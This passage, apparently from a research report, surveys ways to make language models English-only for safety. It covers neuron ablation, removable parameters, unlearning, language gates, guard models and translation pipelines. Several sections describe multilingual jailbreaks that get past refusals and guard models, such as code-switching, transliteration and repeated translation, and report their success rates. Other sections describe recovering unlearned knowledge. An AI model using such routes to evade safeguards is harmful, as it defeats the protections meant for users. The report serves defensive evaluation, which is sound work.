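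The models' representations were so similar that a single rotation, calculated from pairs of translated sentences, could convert one model's into another's. Researchers took the English model's internal state while it was completing a sentence about a country's capital, rotated it and inserted it into the German model. The German model then usually gave the capital that the English model was about to give. The method worked for five target languages.

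This does not show that an English model can read German. The researchers had to calculate the rotation from translated sentences, and the English model does not contain it. If a user types German, the model still has to connect the unfamiliar words to concepts it knows. The separation was also not quite complete, because up to 0.1 per cent of a 1,000-megabyte corpus, or one megabyte, could have been English.

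The result matters more for how hard it would be to add a language later. If an English model's concepts are arranged much like a German model's, teaching it German mostly means connecting German words to concepts it already has. Perfectly filtering the training data could therefore produce a model that doesn't understand German but can learn it quickly.

### Switching off the neurons for one language

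A developer who already has a multilingual model might look for the parts that handle a particular language and disable them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched for such parts among a model's neurons, the small units in each layer that become active in response to some inputs and not others. They fed models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of several languages and recorded how often each neuron was active. They then calculated the entropy of each neuron's activity across the languages:

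entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is how often the neuron was active in language k, divided by the total over all the languages so that the shares add up to 1. A neuron equally active in seven languages has an entropy of log 7, or about 1.95. If it is active on 60 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of tokens in each of the other six, its entropy is about 0.47. Tang and colleagues treated the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, after excluding those that were rarely active in any language.

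This selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest Llama 2 model. Most were near the start of the model, where it turns words into concepts, or near the end, where it turns concepts back into words. The second layer alone had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. English had 836, compared with roughly 5,000 or 6,000 for every other language. The researchers suggest that English needed few because it dominated the training text. In 2025, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* also found that English had the fewest in every model. In some models, languages such as Quechua, Swahili and Tamil had a very high share.

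That layout is promising for anyone who wants to remove a language, because the relevant parts seem few and easy to find. Switching them off did make answers worse. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random ones | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
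| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model lost much, but far from all, of its Chinese. Switching off the Spanish neurons also hurt French almost as much as switching off the French ones did, so languages can't be removed cleanly one at a time. That would matter less to a developer who wanted to keep only English.

One sample answer shows that the model still understood a question in Simplified Chinese with the neurons for that language switched off. The question asked it to imagine standing on top of Everest, and it described being there, though in a jumble of Traditional Chinese and English.

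Some of these neurons may respond more to a writing system than to a language. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the languages share characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same entropy measure and emphasizes script in its title. If the neurons do respond mainly to script, disabling those for Hindi in its usual script might leave the model able to read Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it.

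### Confining a language to a removable part

A developer can also decide before training where the model will store a language, rather than search for it afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved about 3 per cent of each layer for Spanish. When the model trained on text labelled as Spanish, only the reserved part could change. For a quarter of the English text, they switched the reserved part off so the model learned to work without it. The rest of the text trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

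The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. In one run the researchers left 20 per cent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved part was removed, the model predicted Spanish no better than an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The researchers call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage, and here it was about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. In tests on models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage was lower in the larger models. Under ordinary filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

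Removing the model's Spanish made its English somewhat worse. With 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered text that was 80 per cent of the way through training. A developer would therefore have to train for longer to get equally good English.

This is the strongest evidence that a language can be removed, but it comes from a model thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot. The model was also trained on children's stories, which have a far narrower vocabulary than the web. Shilov and colleagues measured how well it predicted Spanish text, not whether it could act on a Spanish request. A model this small that predicts Spanish poorly probably understands it poorly too, but a large model might work out the general meaning of a request from a few familiar words.

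The method also has to be used from the start of training, so it can't remove Spanish from an existing model. A developer can get two models from one training run, a full version and one without the reserved part, and the researchers suggest giving the full version to trusted users. A company could similarly offer a multilingual model to some customers and an English one to others, although the full version may be weak in the removable subject. In a later experiment with biology, the full model trained with the researchers' default settings knew about as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computation. With looser settings, the figure was 30 per cent.

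### Suppressing output in a chosen language

For a model that has already been trained, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found a way to make it stop writing in a chosen language. They gave Zephyr-7B, an open model, the beginnings of English passages, some with an instruction to continue in French and some without. A simple classifier learned to tell the two apart from the model's internal state. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of possible states, λ, that roughly stands for "answer in French". Further training then moved the model's states towards

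h − c⟨h, λ⟩λ

where h is the original state, ⟨h, λ⟩ is how far h extends in the direction λ, and c sets the strength. With c = 1 this would remove exactly the part of the state that lies along the French direction. The researchers used c = 68 for languages, which pushes the state a long way in the opposite direction.

They then told the model to continue passages in each language and checked how often a language detector found that language in the result.

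| Language requested | Original model | After suppression | Original model with no language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99% | 26% | 22% |
| Spanish | 100% | 25% | 22% |
| Japanese | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | 89% | 3% | 0% |

The last column shows that the detector reported French or Spanish in about a fifth of passages even when nobody had asked for them. The remaining 26 and 25 per cent are therefore close to what it would report for a model that ignored the request. English appeared in at least 96 per cent of the continuations, so the model mostly continued in English.

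Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.4 to between 50.0 and 53.0. Suppressing a language probably accounts for only part of this drop, because the researchers also trained the model on texts about hazardous biology and hacking to make it forget that knowledge.

All the passages were in English, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could still read French. Dang and colleagues accept that their method may only mask what a model knows. An attacker who wrote to such a model in French might well get a useful answer in English.

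### Why removing a fact is a different problem

Most research on unlearning in several languages is about removing facts. These studies have repeatedly found that a model can stop giving a fact in one language and still give it in another.

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, added false news stories in one of nine languages to a Llama 3 model's training and then tried to make the model unlearn them. When the stories were in English, unlearning in English cut false answers by 94 per cent, whatever language the question was in. When the stories were in another language, unlearning in English cut false answers by 90 per cent for English questions, but by at most 55 per cent for questions in the language of the stories. Unlearning in both English and that language removed nearly all the false answers. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages instead more than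 doubled false answers in the low-resource languages left out.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), the models learned facts about invented authors. When Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in German, unlearning them in English reduced its score on German questions from 90 to 49, while unlearning them in German reduced it to 4. Skow and colleagues tested far more languages, in 174 combinations of language and script. One common unlearning method removed the facts completely in the original language, but reached 90 per cent removal in fewer than a fifth of the other languages. Unlearning could also fail to carry over between two scripts of the same language. In one example, unlearning a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script,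 the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

The layout Tang and colleagues found helps to explain these results. Different languages lead to the same concepts in the middle layers of the model, so a fact stored there can be accessed and expressed in many languages. Xiang and colleagues compared models before and after unlearning and found that it had hardly changed these shared layers. It had mostly changed the later layers, where the model turns concepts into words. By adjusting the model's internal state in a single direction, they recovered about 50 per cent of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma, without retraining.

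Failures to remove facts from a model are not direct evidence that languages can't be removed. Removing a fact means erasing knowledge that the model can reach through many languages, whereas removing a language means blocking one route to that knowledge and leaving everything else intact. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes to a model's deep layers failed to erase facts, while changes to its shallow layers ruined its ability in other languages. This suggests that a developer who wants an English-only model could start with the shallow layers, since the damage to other languages may be the aim, provided English survives.

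The warning about tests does carry over to language removal. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2 memorise personal details in five languages and then unlearn them in English. When asked about those details in English, German, Korean and Russian, the model answered in Chinese, and some of its answers were correct. It still scored zero, and the unlearning appeared completely successful, because the scoring method compared each answer with the expected words in the language of the question. A test of language removal could go wrong in the same way if it counted an English answer to a French question as a failure to understand French.

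### Relearning a language

Anyone who can train a model further can try to teach it a language again. This matters most for open models, which people can download and modify, and for services that let customers train their own versions.

Shilov and colleagues tested retraining on a different model, with 254 million parameters, from which they had removed knowledge of biology. They trained it on equal parts biology and other text until it did as well on biology as a model that had never lost that knowledge. This took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, the same number of steps as for a model trained on strictly filtered text. When they had instead used a standard unlearning method to remove the knowledge from a finished model, retraining took only 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens.

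So removing material during training can be about as lasting as never training on it. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in its original training text, which suggests that little had survived. But anyone with the weights of a small model and some computing power could find that much Spanish text and train on it. Spanish might also come back faster than biology did, because in the language experiment the researchers let Spanish text update the table that represents each token, and did not reserve a removable part of that table. They did not try to retrain the model after removing Spanish.

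A user who can't train the model may still be able to teach it a language in the prompt. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues tested this by giving models material from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The best results were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

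These were models from 2023 and 2024, and Kalamang is a very obscure language. Dictionaries and translated sentences are easy to find for Spanish or Swahili. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak against information supplied in the prompt. An English-only model that can search the web or use a translation program could also handle other languages without the user's help.

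It is less clear that teaching a model a language in the prompt would help an attacker. Someone who has English translations could ask in English, and the model would refuse as it normally does. The new language would be a threat only if the model understood it but refused harmful requests in it less often than in English. Wei and colleagues' argument about mismatched generalization gives some reason to expect this, because safety training would not have covered the new ability. The translation tests don't measure refusals, so they can't show whether it happens.

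### What an English-only model would lose

English text often includes other languages, in the names of foreign people and places, Latin terms in law and biology, quotations, song titles and recent borrowings that dictionaries still mark as French. A model can learn what such phrases mean from the mixed-language lines that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found, but a perfect filter would remove many of those lines. The model would then be worse at reading English books and articles that quote another language.

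Shilov and colleagues' work on biology gives some idea of how losses spread to neighbouring subjects. When they filtered out only the articles labelled as biology, the model knew about as much medicine, chemistry and environmental science as an ordinary model trained with 7 per cent less computation. The figure rose to 67 per cent when they filtered out those related subjects as well, and was 38 per cent when they used the removable part instead. Nobody has measured the equivalent for languages, but a stricter filter would likewise leave less foreign text in the training data and remove more useful English.

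People who write only in English would notice the loss too. A historian might need the gist of a German letter, and a traveller might want to know what a sign says. Translation and language teaching would disappear, as would some uses that make people safer, such as checking messages in other languages for threats.

### Small specialised models and large general ones

A small model with a narrow job can be made almost unable to use other languages. A company could train a model from scratch to sort English customer messages, using only text that it had checked, and the model would understand little else. If some foreign text slipped through, a removable part of the model could absorb most of what the model learned from it. Users would lose little, since they only wanted the model to sort English messages. However, such a model probably has little harmful knowledge for a jailbreak to extract.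 Many small specialised models are also adapted from larger general ones, so they start out with the larger models' languages.

There is currently no known way to make a large general model unable to use other languages. Filtering the training data of a model that size still leaves billions of tokens in other languages, and methods applied after training have mainly stopped models from writing a language. Removing a language during training has worked for one language in a tiny model and could in principle work for more. But nobody has shown that it can leave a large model unable to understand requests in a hundred languages while keeping its English intact.

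An incomplete removal could even make the model less safe. As an invented example, suppose a model can act on 95 per cent of harmful requests in some language and refuses 95 per cent of those, so just under 5 per cent of attacks succeed. If the removal cuts the share it can act on to 60 per cent but also lowers its refusal rate on those requests to 80 per cent, 12 per cent of attacks succeed. None of the experiments above measured refusals after removing a language. But a model needs to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so a developer can't assume that weakening a language will leave refusals in that language unchanged. It is easier to leave the model's languages alone and put a filter in front of it.

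## Blocking or translating requests before the model sees them

A language gate has to identify the language of a request before passing or blocking it. Most identification programs look at short sequences of letters, which occur at different rates in different languages. The program estimates the probability that the request is in each language it covers, and the operator sets a threshold. An English-only gate might pass a request only if the probability of English is at least 90 per cent. Raising the threshold lets less foreign text through but blocks more English.

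Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 950,000 of them in English. If its language filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the English messages and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the others, it blocks 9,500 English messages and lets 2,500 non-English ones through. It also blocks 47,500 non-English messages as intended, and presumably nearly all of those are harmless.

A developer could allow every language in which it has tested the model's refusals, which would turn away far fewer people than allowing only English.

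### Supported-language lists

Developers publish lists of supported languages that could be used to block requests in other languages, but they generally don't use them that way. Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, and Meta warns in its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) that it has not optimized or safety-tuned the models for any others. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the same number for Llama 3.2 and 3.3.

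Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the documentation for one of the Llama 4 models, includes a suggested system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The prompt lists the 12 supported languages and tells the model to reply in whichever language the user writes, but it doesn't tell the model to refuse messages in other languages. Someone who downloads the model and writes to it in Swahili, which isn't on the list, gets whatever answer it can produce. A company that wants to block unsupported languages has to build its own filter.

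Sellers of guard services also list the languages they support. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers can put around any model. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS warns that the filters are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported". For harmful content and jailbreak attempts, the Classic version covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard version lists 84 languages and script variants, but AWS has tuned the filters for 17 of these and only tested them on the rest.

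Language coverage also depends on the function. Customers can name topics for the service to block, and this works in Amharic, Hausa and Zulu, none of which is on the list for harmful content. Yoruba is on neither list. The lists also change quickly. AWS added Spanish and French in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024) and introduced the Standard version six months later (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025).

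Microsoft gives a milder warning about its Azure AI Content Safety service. The service's *Language support* page lists eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested most of the models. The models can work in many other languages, but the quality may vary, and Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing. A few functions work only in English.

A company that relies on such a guard has good reason to block requests in languages the guard doesn't support. Otherwise, a request in Yoruba reaches the model even though the guard can't judge it. Blocking only unsupported languages would still let through dozens of others, so it would restrict users much less than allowing only English.

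### Text that is hard to identify

A language identification program needs enough text, and many messages to a chatbot are only a few words long. The word *gift* on its own could be English for a present or German for poison. Names, numbers and computer code give even less indication of the language. The program that Blevins and Zettlemoyer used wrongly flagged many lines of English dialogue as foreign, and a gate could make the same mistake with short or informal messages.

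Code-switching causes a different problem. Most gates give the whole message one label, so a mostly English message is likely to pass, including the part that isn't English. An operator could check each word instead, but then the gate would stop an English speaker who asks what *Schadenfreude* means.

The third difficulty is transliteration, which means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. A program trained on Hindi only in its usual script may mistake *aap kaise hain?* ("how are you?") for another language or give no clear answer. This is presumably why AWS lists some Latin-script versions separately. It lists Latin-script Hindi for blocking topics the customer chooses, but not for detecting harmful content or jailbreak attempts.

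These failures matter more if the model behind the gate also refuses such text less often. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. It paired 385 harmful requests with harmless counterparts and put every request, harmful or harmless, into four forms: a plain translation, a code-switched version, a transliteration, and a version machine-translated several times. Across 18 languages, this made 55,440 prompts.

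The code-switched prompts were mostly in English, so an ordinary gate would probably have passed many of them. When the other language was Zulu, attacks succeeded 85 per cent of the time on Llama and 62 per cent on Aya. The effects of transliteration varied widely, with success rates of 98 or 99 per cent for Korean on Llama and Aya, but zero for French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba on Aya and Qwen.

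Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. They judged coherence only by a response's language, length and characters, so a fluent answer that missed the point still counted. Some of the highest success rates therefore probably include many responses from models that didn't understand the prompt. The results still show that these models often failed to refuse text that a gate would struggle to identify. The researchers didn't test any gates, so it is unknown how often one would have stopped these prompts.

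### Two uses of translation

A system can translate a Swahili request into English instead of blocking it. The effect on the answer depends on which part of the system receives the translation.

| Arrangement | Guard model reads | Main model reads | Possible effect of a translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for the guard | English copy | Original request | The guard wrongly blocks or passes the request |
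| Translate-first pipeline | English translation, if there is a guard | English translation | The main model answers a different question |

The Tanzanian farmer asked which *dawa* is suitable for storing maize. If the translator writes "drug" and only the guard receives the translation, the guard will probably let the odd question through, though at worst it will wrongly block it. If the question gets through, the main model receives the original Swahili and answers what the farmer asked.

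A guard also gives the system a second chance to stop a harmful request. If it misses a share m of harmful requests, and the main model gives harmful answers to a share a of the requests that get past it, then:

combined attack success rate = m × a

If a guard misses 30 per cent of harmful requests and the model behind it would answer 10 per cent on its own, the combined system would answer 3 per cent, assuming the two fail independently. That assumption fits mistranslations fairly well, because a mistranslation that hides the harm from the guard doesn't hide it from the main model. But a request whose purpose is disguised in any language may get past both, which would raise the combined rate.

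A guard can only add to the main model's refusals. If it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless requests and the main model wrongly refuses 6 per cent of the rest, together they refuse 10.7 per cent of harmless requests. Translating requests into English, by contrast, could in principle reduce the main model's over-refusals, if the model judges harmless requests more accurately in English.

### X-Guard and its translator

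Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built *X-Guard*, which translates text from 132 languages into English before judging it. One module identifies the language and sends English straight to the judge. Text in any other language goes to a translation model, and if the module detects several languages in one message, the system translates each part separately. The judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, writes a short assessment of the English text, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the kind of harm. The main model can still work from the original text.

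To train the judge, Upadhayay and Behzadan collected about 100,000 examples and had several other models label them. They counted an example as unsafe if at least two of those models labelled it unsafe. They tested the finished system on 500 English texts and their translations. It labelled 97.2 per cent correctly in English but only 70.4 per cent across all 132 languages.

Since the judge always reads English, most of that drop must come from translation, and the researchers traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. A comparison with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to read eight languages directly, suggests the same. The table gives the share of texts that each system labelled correctly.

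| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

With only about 500 texts per language, the difference in Portuguese is too small to mean much. X-Guard's poor French score is more revealing, because good French translation has been available for years. Its small translator originally handled about 50 languages, and the researchers suspect that extending it to 132 made it worse at each one. A better translator would probably close much of the gap in French, so these results are only weak evidence against translating text for the guard in general. The researchers call X-Guard a proof of concept.

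On 100 prompts that mixed languages, half of them harmful, X-Guard was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and about 50 per cent for guessing.

### Guards that read the original

A guard that understands many languages can check requests without translating them. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained one with about half a billion parameters that covers 100 languages, using examples in only 13. They started from a small model that had already learned to represent all 100 languages and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similar those representations were. They then trained the model on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, expecting what it learned from Hindi, for example, to carry over to Marathi.

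CREST largely kept its English performance in 11 low-resource languages that it had not trained on. Bansal and Mishra report that its larger version, averaged over six test sets, had an F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in those languages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags with the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. The losses are much smaller than X-Guard's, though the tests differ and F1 isn't the same as accuracy.

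CREST scored 93.3 on MultiJail, but MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100. On XSTest, which also includes harmless requests, CREST scored 69.8. This suggests that it often misjudges harmless requests, which MultiJail can't measure.

The study also tested CREST on a set of texts in Indian languages, where it scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on English translations. WalledGuard, a guard of similar size that covers only English, scored 88.1 on the translations, and a larger guard called PolyGuard scored 91.4. So for these texts, translating and then using a good English guard worked better than using CREST on the originals. Bansal and Mishra didn't run the other guards on the originals, so it's unclear whether PolyGuard needed the translation.

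Translation can also make a capable judge less accurate. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) used GPT-4o to decide whether responses in ten languages were safe. In preliminary tests, it judged them more accurately in the original language than in English translation. Ifebi and colleagues translated every response, because the guard they used as a judge is less reliable outside English. Both choices make sense, because translation loses information but may still help a judge that is weak in the original language.

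### Nineteen guards for agents

Tests of agent guards isolate the effect of language more cleanly. Before an agent uses a tool, the guard reads the user's request, the agent's actions so far and the action it proposes, then decides whether to allow that action. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 1,220 proposed actions in settings such as banking and travel, 868 of them safe and 352 unsafe. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, so the correct verdict on each action stayed the same.

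They ran 19 guards on these actions and collected 489,000 verdicts. Guards can change a verdict for trivial reasons, so the researchers also measured how often this happened when they altered only the spaces in the English request, and subtracted that rate. They also tested six English rewordings. These changed the verdicts of each general-purpose model used as a guard by at most 1.4 percentage points above this baseline, and every guard whose verdicts changed at all changed more of them when the language changed.

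The table gives the results for some of the guards in Amharic, where the largest errors appeared. The changes are in percentage points.

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in English | Change in Amharic | Unsafe actions caught in English | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | 33.8% | +5.0 | 97.7% | +1.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 35.0% | +0.2 | 100% | 0.0 |
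| Gemma 4 (12B) | 30.3% | +2.8 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano (9B) | 17.2% | −1.4 | 54.0% | −7.4 |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | 7.1% | +1.8 | 89.2% | +0.3 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, the strongest commercial systems in the study, shifted by about a point at most, although the researchers ran only Gemini in Swahili and Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions, except Qwen 3.8, which blocked slightly fewer in most of the languages. Recall, the share of unsafe actions that a guard catches, fell by a statistically significant amount only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But the results didn't divide neatly by size, since TS-Guard is small and mainly blocked more harmless actions.

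Guards generally changed more verdicts when the request was in a rarer language. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the rate of changed verdicts was 1.5 points above the baseline in French, 3.1 in Turkish and 4.4 in Amharic. The four guards built specifically to judge agents, including TS-Guard, changed their verdicts most often. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1 per cent of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. It made fewer errors in Swahili than in English, though, because it blocked fewer harmless actions, 44 per cent of which it had blocked in English.

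Most of the changes came from a few long requests. Putting one ordinary request for a hotel recommendation in Turkish raised the share of the agent's actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12 to 92 per cent. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that some guards seem to react to the mismatch when the request is in one language and the agent's notes restate it in English. They suggest that others seem more likely to block actions just because the request is in a foreign language, since their verdicts changed more when the notes didn't restate the request.

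Gemini's verdicts were stable in this test because the agent's actions gave it everything it needed, not because of good language skills. It gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request. The actions alone might not be enough when an action is safe only because the user asked for it, as with a large bank transfer.

There were only 58 distinct requests, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, and they checked those translations with other models.

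### Who gains from translating for the guard

Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't test translating the request back into English, but their results suggest who would benefit. If the translation were perfect, the guard would receive the same input as in the English condition. Amharic speakers whose agent uses Nemotron 3.5 would then have about 50 fewer harmless actions blocked in every 1,000. With Nemotron Nano, the guard would catch 540 of every 1,000 unsafe actions rather than 466.

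The strongest guards would gain almost nothing from translation, and an imperfect translator could only introduce errors. ShieldAgent would block more harmless actions, because it is stricter in English. These effects are small compared with the differences between guards. Even after a perfect translation, Nemotron 3.5 would block a third of harmless actions, whereas Gemini blocks about one in 80 in any of the tested languages. An operator who can use a stronger guard will usually help non-English users more by switching to it than by translating for a weak one.

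### Replacing the request with English

In a translate-first pipeline, translation can change the main model's behaviour as well as the guard's. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) used this effect as an early defence. They translated English jailbreaks through three unrelated languages in turn and then back into English. They expected this to replace unusual or evasive wording with more common words, making the harm easier for the model to recognize. The translated prompts were 6 to 7 per cent shorter and had almost 20 per cent fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common ones.

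The attack success rate on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, fell from 0.98 to 0.26, or to 0.52 with only one intermediate language. Answers to harmless requests also got worse. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 357 after the same treatment. A user would notice 78 fewer correct answers in 500, although Yung and colleagues describe this as preserving more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

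This is mainly of historical interest because the models are old, the attacks were all in English, and the researchers left other languages to future work. A translate-first pipeline also translates a Swahili request only once, which should distort it less than four translations in a row but may give less protection.

There is some evidence of the opposite effect. In *Minionese*, repeatedly translated prompts often got past refusals more easily than plain translations did. The attack success rate rose from 14 to 51 per cent against Aya in Korean, and from 15 to 48 per cent against Llama in Hindi. The final prompts were in Korean or Hindi, so this wasn't a test of translating prompts into English before the model sees them. But the two results are compatible. Yung and colleagues started with disguised requests, so simpler wording could expose the harm. The requests Ifebi and colleagues used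 were already plain, so translation could only make the harm less clear.

Very few published tests of translate-first pipelines measure both refusals and over-refusals. Defences in general have had little testing outside English. Atil and colleagues reviewed recent defences and found only one that its developers had tried in another language.

The results of Al Sahili and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how much a translation pipeline could help small models. Llama-3.1-8B refused unsafe requests 28 percentage points less often in Turkish than in English, and perfect translation would recover that difference. It would also at least halve Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusals outside English. Real translators would achieve less, because the study's English requests were the originals rather than translations. Some versions of Grok would give harmful answers more often even after perfect translation,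 because they refuse less often in English.

A proper test would give the same model matched harmful and harmless requests from native speakers, both directly and through the pipeline. It would also need to record separately when the model fails to understand a request.

### Translators that refuse or soften

Any system that translates requests as a safety measure needs a translator that reproduces harmful text faithfully. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models were trained on too little harmful text, so they gave theirs extra training on translations that included it. The model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages it already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1 in the new ones. The extra training would probably have raised the scores even if their suspicion was wrong, because it also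 gave the model more examples of these languages.

A team at the Chinese company Ant Group takes a similar precaution in *SingGuard* (2026). After translating the training examples for its guard, the team checks each one again and discards those that no longer match their labels.

A general-purpose language model usually translates better than a small specialised one, but its safety training may make it refuse to translate a harmful request or tone the request down. If it refuses, the system can either block the request or pass on the original. Blocking means that harmless requests are also rejected when the translator refuses them by mistake, while passing on the original removes the protection that translation was meant to provide.

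Softening in translation is harder to notice. Suppose someone receives a threatening message in Swahili, pastes it into a chatbot and asks in Swahili whether to go to the police. If the translator turns the threat into something like "I will come and see you", a main model that receives only the translation may tell the user there is nothing to worry about. If the translation goes only to the guard, the guard passes the request and the main model still receives the original threat.

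## Making the model reason or answer in English

Instead of using a separate translator, a developer can let the model read the original message and require it to write its reasoning trace, its answer or both in English.

### Setting the language

Models often fail to reason in the language they are told to use. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open reasoning models with questions in 11 languages. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters reasoned in the requested language on 46 per cent of problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. When told to reason in French, it almost always used English. The same model followed instructions to reason in English much more reliably, failing only on 7 per cent of the Chinese questions.

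Writing the first words of the trace for the model is more reliable. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, so a trace that begins in French usually continues in French. When Qi and colleagues opened each trace with a sentence in the chosen language, the share of traces in that language rose from 46 to 98 per cent. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar gain for s1, a model made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning. When the chosen language was low-resource, the largest version wrote 6 per cent of its reasoning in that language with a standing instruction and 91 per cent with fixed opening words.

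A developer can also build the preference into the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek used a language-consistency reward to train its R1 model. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) gave one point for a correct answer, which could then earn half a point for its format and another half for reasoning in the chosen language. After training, models rewarded for English used it in 90.7 per cent of their attempts, and models rewarded for the language of the question used that in 94.9 per cent. The method can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows, so the study left out cases where fewer than 2.5 per cent of a model's reasoning traces were in the target language before training.

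### How much already happens in English

Many open reasoning models already reason in English without being forced to. According to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), their traces are overwhelmingly in English whatever the language of the question, and the models return to that language only for the final response. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, also saw models switch to English partway through a trace when the whole prompt was in another language. A little training is enough to produce this behaviour. Qwen2.5 originally replied in the language of the question, but after training on 1,000 English examples it reasoned and answered mainly in English.

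For each of the four languages that the s1 researchers examined closely, at least 92.5 per cent of the sentences in the model's reasoning traces were purely English. In most of the other sentences, the model quoted a phrase from the question and worked out in English what it meant. Given a Japanese problem about fibre for a robe, for example, it quoted the words for "half of that", decided that "that" meant the blue fibre, and considered how a different Japanese wording would have changed the sum. A model would need to do the same with *dawa* in the farmer's question.

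Models also seem to rely on English even when their output contains none. Tang and colleagues' work on neurons suggested that languages share a space of concepts in a model's middle layers. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as finding that this space is biased towards English in models trained mostly on English.

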